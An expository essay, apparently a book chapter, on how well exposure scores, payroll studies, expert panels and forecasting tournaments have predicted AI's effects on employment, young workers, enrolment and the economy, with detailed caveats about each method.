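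The social limit has also weakened. In 2013 chatbots could not convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human, even in plain text. Broady and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56% for people. This does not prove that a chatbot can do a social worker's job, because choosing the right answer on such a test is easier than calming an angry customer. Robots have also become better at handling objects and recovering from mistakes, but the number of roofers, whose job Frey and Osborne gave a 90% probability of automation, grew 5% from 2019 to 2024.

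Frey and Osborne had concluded that automation would mainly affect low-paid workers with little education. Once computers could write and program, researchers needed a new ranking of jobs.

### Scoring tasks instead of occupations

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, supplied one in 2023. They produced exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist. They asked of each task in O\*NET whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. People rated the tasks and so did GPT-4, and most later studies use GPT-4's ratings:

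| Could AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|
| No | 0 |
| Yes, but only with extra software or the ability to read images | 0.5 |
| Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 |

An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. Suppose a clerk spends half her time on tasks that score 1, a quarter on tasks that score 0.5 and a quarter on tasks that score 0. If tasks are weighted by time, her job scores 0.625. This does not mean that a computer will take 62.5% of her job, or that she has a 62.5% chance of losing it.

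*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) shows how much the count of exposed workers depends on the middle score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software, which is a choice rather than a measurement. With that score, 36 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 overall. The number would be 5.5 million if those tasks counted for nothing and 74 million if they counted in full.

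In the 2023 scores, exposure rises with pay, the reverse of Frey and Osborne's pattern. It averages 0.50 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth.

### Predicting who would use AI

Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with how people later used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Across 756 occupations, the correlation was 0.64, so the scores accounted for about 41% of the variation in use. This correlation is much stronger than any between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and employment.

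However, the comparison makes the scores look more accurate than it should, because Anthropic's measure of use counts a task only if Eloundou's team had scored it at least 0.5. People may have used Claude for tasks that the team scored 0, but the measure records those tasks as unused, so the comparison could not show that a score of 0 was too low.

Mouchel and colleagues therefore also looked only at the tasks that the 2023 scores had rated as feasible. They compared pairs of tasks, one that people had used Claude for and one that they had not. The first had the higher score 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The scores separated office work from roofing fairly well, but were poor at predicting which office tasks people would bring to a chatbot. This is partly because feasible tasks could score only 0.5 or 1, so many pairs tied.

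Even a perfect forecast of how people will use AI would not be enough to predict employment. If AI halves the time a report takes, a firm may employ half as many people to write reports, or it may order twice as many reports. Housewives with washing machines did more laundry, and offices with printers used more paper.

Broady and colleagues' figures show how little one can learn about changes in employment from AI use alone. Proofreaders and technical writers had the same score, 0.38, for how far Copilot could help with their work, but between 2019 and 2024 the number of proofreaders fell by 33% and the number of technical writers rose by 9%. Total employment rose by 4% in the 38 occupations where Copilot could help most and fell by about 1% in the 35 where it could help least. The scores come from conversations in 2024, so they were not forecasts.

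### Young workers in exposed occupations

Total employment can also hide what happens to particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure scores.

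They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 had a different experience:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | +10% |
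| All occupations | −2% |

For every 100 young workers in jobs exposed to AI in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If their number had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs, there would have been 110. The actual figure is 19% lower, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. If a graduate takes a warehouse job because she cannot find an office job, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of young people in these firms fell by only 2%, although the firms' overall workforce grew.

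Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. Beginners' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them. Where people use it more as an assistant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose somewhat. Basic pay changed little in either case. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, while it helps people who have learned from experience.

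### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics can find plenty of support in the team's own checks.

Education is probably the most important confounder. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates reduced the difference to 9 points, which was only marginally significant. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The true figure could be near either number.

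Critics also point out that young workers' employment in exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT. These workers had done unusually well early in the pandemic, when office work could continue at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that those gains had disappeared by late 2022. Relative employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30, so about 17 points of the fall cannot be a return to normal.

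The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's clients in the study are also larger than typical firms, so some of the beginners missing from the payroll records may be working for small companies.

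Higher interest rates explain little of the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of beginners, since allowing for them barely changes the estimate. Remote work may explain more. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this when they applied a similar method to payroll data.

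Good evidence shows that young people have fared worse in office jobs exposed to AI, at least in larger firms. AI is plausibly part of the reason, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to replace a task. No one knows how much of the 19% is due to AI.

### Whether anyone expected it

Neither set of scores could have predicted the age pattern, since both give a 23-year-old programmer the same score as a 50-year-old one. One suggested explanation for the pattern is that AI replaces beginners and helps their seniors. Frey and Osborne came close to this idea when they discussed law. They put legal assistants at high risk and lawyers at low risk, and expected legal research software to help the lawyers. But they compared different occupations, and never considered that the effects might differ between younger and older workers in the same one.

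Early experiments with chatbots looked promising for beginners. In 2023 Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support workers by 14% on average and by about a third among the least experienced, while the most experienced gained little. The experiment measured output per worker, so a forecaster could not tell from it whether firms would want more beginners or need fewer because each could do more.

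Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the clearest warning in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He named the right group three months before the first version of the payroll study, but the gap had already been opening for more than two years, so he was partly describing something employers and graduates could already see. An 11% fall is also much less than half, though his deadline runs to 2030.

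### Fewer computer science students

Students can react to news about jobs before economists agree on what it means. Computer and information science was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects at American colleges, but the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the colleges' enrolment records, has reported falling numbers, with a steeper fall among graduate students than undergraduates. The decline continued in autumn 2026.

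Exposure scores rate what AI can do for a worker such as a programmer, which is a first-order effect. They were not built to predict the indirect effects that follow, when employers decide how many beginners to hire and students choose what to study after seeing whom employers hire. A high score for programming doesn't show whether students will leave the subject or enroll in greater numbers to learn about AI.

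Forecasters might have done better by looking at earlier cases. After the dot-com crash, the number of students starting computer science degrees at American research universities fell by about half between 2000 and 2006. Anyone who expected fewer jobs for young programmers could have used that precedent to forecast a fall in enrolment.

AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Press reports link the fall to AI and to the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but technology companies had been cutting staff since 2022 for other reasons. Stricter visa rules may explain part of the larger fall among graduate students, many of whom come from abroad.

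Most students who chose not to study computing in 2026 would have graduated in about 2030. After that, the number of young programmers could fall because fewer people have trained, even if employers want more of them. A payroll comparison like Brynjolfsson's would show this as a wider gap, and a researcher who did not also check enrolment could mistake a shortage of applicants for a shortage of jobs.

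## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments on AI's effects

Frey and Osborne put no date on their estimate of 47%. Several organisations now ask hundreds of people for dated, numerical forecasts about AI and combine the answers.

### From many judgements to one forecast

Suppose five people estimate the chance that fewer Americans will have jobs in 2030 than in 2025, and answer 5%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 90%. The average is 36% and the median is 25%. Organisers usually prefer the median because one extreme answer cannot move it far. Combining answers cannot remove an error that everyone shares. When the question is about a quantity, each person gives a range of values with probabilities, and the organisers combine the ranges in a similar way. The online platform Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, according to its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Unlike a typical Delphi survey,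 most of these panels do not press their members to agree.

A forecasting question needs an answer that nobody will dispute later. "By what percentage will US employment change between 2025 and 2035?" meets this requirement because the government publishes the figure, but "Will AI disrupt the job market?" does not. As a result, forecasting questions tend to be about things that somebody already measures.

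### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, and the organisers encouraged them to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

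Four of those answers came from AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do, and from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
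| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the four results, and superforecasters did so by more. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results, so the errors are not independent. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

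The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Companies have to pay for and build the capture plants, so this question is closer to a test of forecasting adoption than the benchmark questions are.

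Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, Albright and Mullins had also found that extending trends worked well in much older forecasts.

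None of the AI results describes an effect on society. The tournament asked about labor force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy, but those questions resolve in 2030. The early scores also don't help in deciding whose long-term views to trust, because accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to how much danger a forecaster saw in the rest of the century.

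### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began a larger project in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions more than 300 experts every month for three years, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports the first forecasts, and the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), implies the starting figure for electricity:

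| Measure (United States) | Starting value | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% |
| Electricity used to train and run AI | About 1% | 7% |
| Adults using AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% |

The public expected 10% of work hours and 12% of ride-hailing trips. Superforecasters expected only 8% of trips.

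The forecast for work hours looks reasonable so far. A national survey of AI use by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of work hours involving AI had reached 5.7% by August 2025. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would be about 17% at the end of 2030, compared with nearly 60% if it kept growing by the same proportion. The median expert therefore seems to expect steady rather than compound growth. Nine months of data are not enough to show when adoption will slow, as it eventually does.

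The electricity forecast will be harder to check, because data centres do not meter AI separately from their other work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. To judge whether AI has reached 7% in 2030, someone will have to estimate its share of the electricity data centres use.

These forecasts mostly concern adoption, a first-order effect, but a few concern indirect effects. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the trend continued. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, roughly the current share and half the 2019 share.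 68% of experts thought AI would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, though nobody has said how to score that forecast.

The panel's early results are about capability, and AI has again advanced faster than the median forecast. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the model solved five of only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

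In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Panellists have revised their views of AI's importance only slightly. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

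### A vote reported as a probability

One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI would write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid version was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance of rapid progress rather than as a predicted share of the panel.

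A share of votes is different from a probability. One panellist might be certain that progress will not be rapid but expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might think there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and that everyone will recognise it if it comes. Both could reasonably answer 25%. The institute corrected its report and announcement after readers pointed out the problem, but the answers remain hard to interpret because some panellists may have assumed the institute wanted a probability and given one.

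One advantage of a vote is that people can count it in 2030 even if they still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. The online post *A major flaw* (2025) also objects that even the slow description was very ambitious, so someone who expected much less progress had to call it the best match. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because a later version of the slow description has AI doing half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished tasks of that length.

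### Large advances in AI, modest growth

The most detailed study of economic effects, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked directly for probabilities. According to the institute's summary of the same title, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then made the same forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and said how likely each scenario was.

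Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, almost the same as the AI specialists did. Even moderate progress would mean AI that could do almost any five-day freelance programming job and robots that washed dishes as fast as people. Yet the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2% or so in most official and private forecasts.

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, but even assuming it happened, their median growth forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%. Their modest forecasts were therefore not mainly due to doubts that AI would improve. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

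In their written reasons, economists pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The historical argument is the one Paul David made about the dynamo, and it was a poor guide to timing.

Even one extra percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. In the rapid case, economists expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from about 62% to 55%, and they attributed around half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The share was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Economists were also very unsure, and in the rapid case their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year.

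Nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the rapid case if AI progress turns out to be slow or moderate, which the economists themselves think will probably happen. The overall forecasts for 2030 will be easier to check, but a recession or a war could change growth by more than the half a percentage point between the economists' forecasts and the official ones.

### Two forecasts of employment in 2035

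Metaculus runs a contest with 93 questions about AI and work and $35,000 in prizes, according to *Labor Automation Tournament*. Anyone can enter, and five forecasters with strong records also take part and explain their reasoning. The Metaculus figures below come from the statistics dashboard of its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 5 December 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a ten-year projection in *Employment Projections* (2026).

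| | Change in US employment, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|
| Official projection | +3.5% |
| Metaculus median | −2.2% |
| Metaculus median if the economy grows | −1.2% |
| Metaculus median if AI stops improving on benchmarks | +0.7% |

The gap between the first two rows is nearly six percentage points, or almost 10 million jobs. But the Bureau does not present its projection as a forecast. It assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with the past, and warns that its methods are unlikely to work if technology advances much faster. It had no data on which industries AI would make more productive, so it left those effects out.

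Metaculus treats the official figure as a rough guide to what would happen with little or no AI, and attributes most of the difference to AI. Its own forecasts only partly support this. If AI stopped improving, the median forecast would rise by about three points, which is half of the gap. The other half could come partly from companies putting today's AI to wider use and partly from things unrelated to AI, such as the risk of a recession in 2035. These differences are approximate because different people answered the different questions.

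The forecasters were also far from sure that employment would fall. The middle half of their combined forecast runs from −11.3% to +4.5%, which includes the official projection. The median has also moved since the site opened earlier in 2026, when Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put it at about −3%. Forecasters then expected 12% of new graduates to be unemployed in 2035, and by December they expected 10.5%. Forecasters who joined later may have brought the figures down, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

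The choice of forecast matters most for particular occupations. Metaculus forecasters expected the number of software developers to fall by about 10% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. The Bureau says students use its projections to choose careers. A student deciding whether to study computing would draw opposite conclusions from the two forecasts. Only the Metaculus forecasters tried to account for AI improving faster than technology has in the past.

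### Revenue and public concern

A few annual forecasting surveys have already produced results on AI's place in the economy and in public opinion. The best documented is by the website AI Digest, which asked people around the end of 2024 to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results for 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI.

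| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those in the 2022 tournament. Their medians were almost exactly right on two of five tests and within 13 percentage points on two more, but they underestimated the score on the fifth, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. They were forecasting only a year ahead and followed AI closely.

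Survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was a few months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, and it grew nearly fivefold. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

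Public concern is the only indirect effect in the survey, since revenue measures adoption. Forecasters expected the share to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2. Some who gave the highest forecasts expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm the public. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they may have overestimated how far others shared their priorities.

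Americans could still have been concerned about AI despite this result, because the poll question lets people name whatever they consider most important, and a person can worry about AI while worrying more about prices. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view. A forecaster who predicted widespread worry would have been right by that measure, though wrong by the one used in the survey.

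One question in the survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' ability to persuade people. The median forecast was 40%, but the question could not be scored because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. The other three ratings all rose, after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

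AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which again asks about revenue and public opinion. State of AI Report's *Predictions index* provides a longer record, in which the publishers of an annual industry report grade their own predictions. They count 53% of 59 predictions since 2018 as correct, or 66% with partial credit. The list mixes technical advances with business events, such as the collapse of Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, so these percentages do not measure how well the publishers foresee social effects.

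### Limits of wording and of the question list

So far, these panels have produced little more than one scored poll question on AI's indirect effects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, also conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its forecasters are.

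The review also shows how much an answer can depend on wording. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. Planners who saw only one of the two dates would get a very different idea of what the researchers believed depending on which one they saw.

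Adding forecasters cannot fill a gap in the list of questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has tried a partial remedy. It twice asked members to answer in their own words, for example by listing things AI cannot do, and turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next survey. This lets members suggest topics the organisers missed, but choosing the most common answers leaves out effects that only one or two people have thought of. Søren Østergaard's warning about psychosis, for example, would probably not have made the list in 2023.
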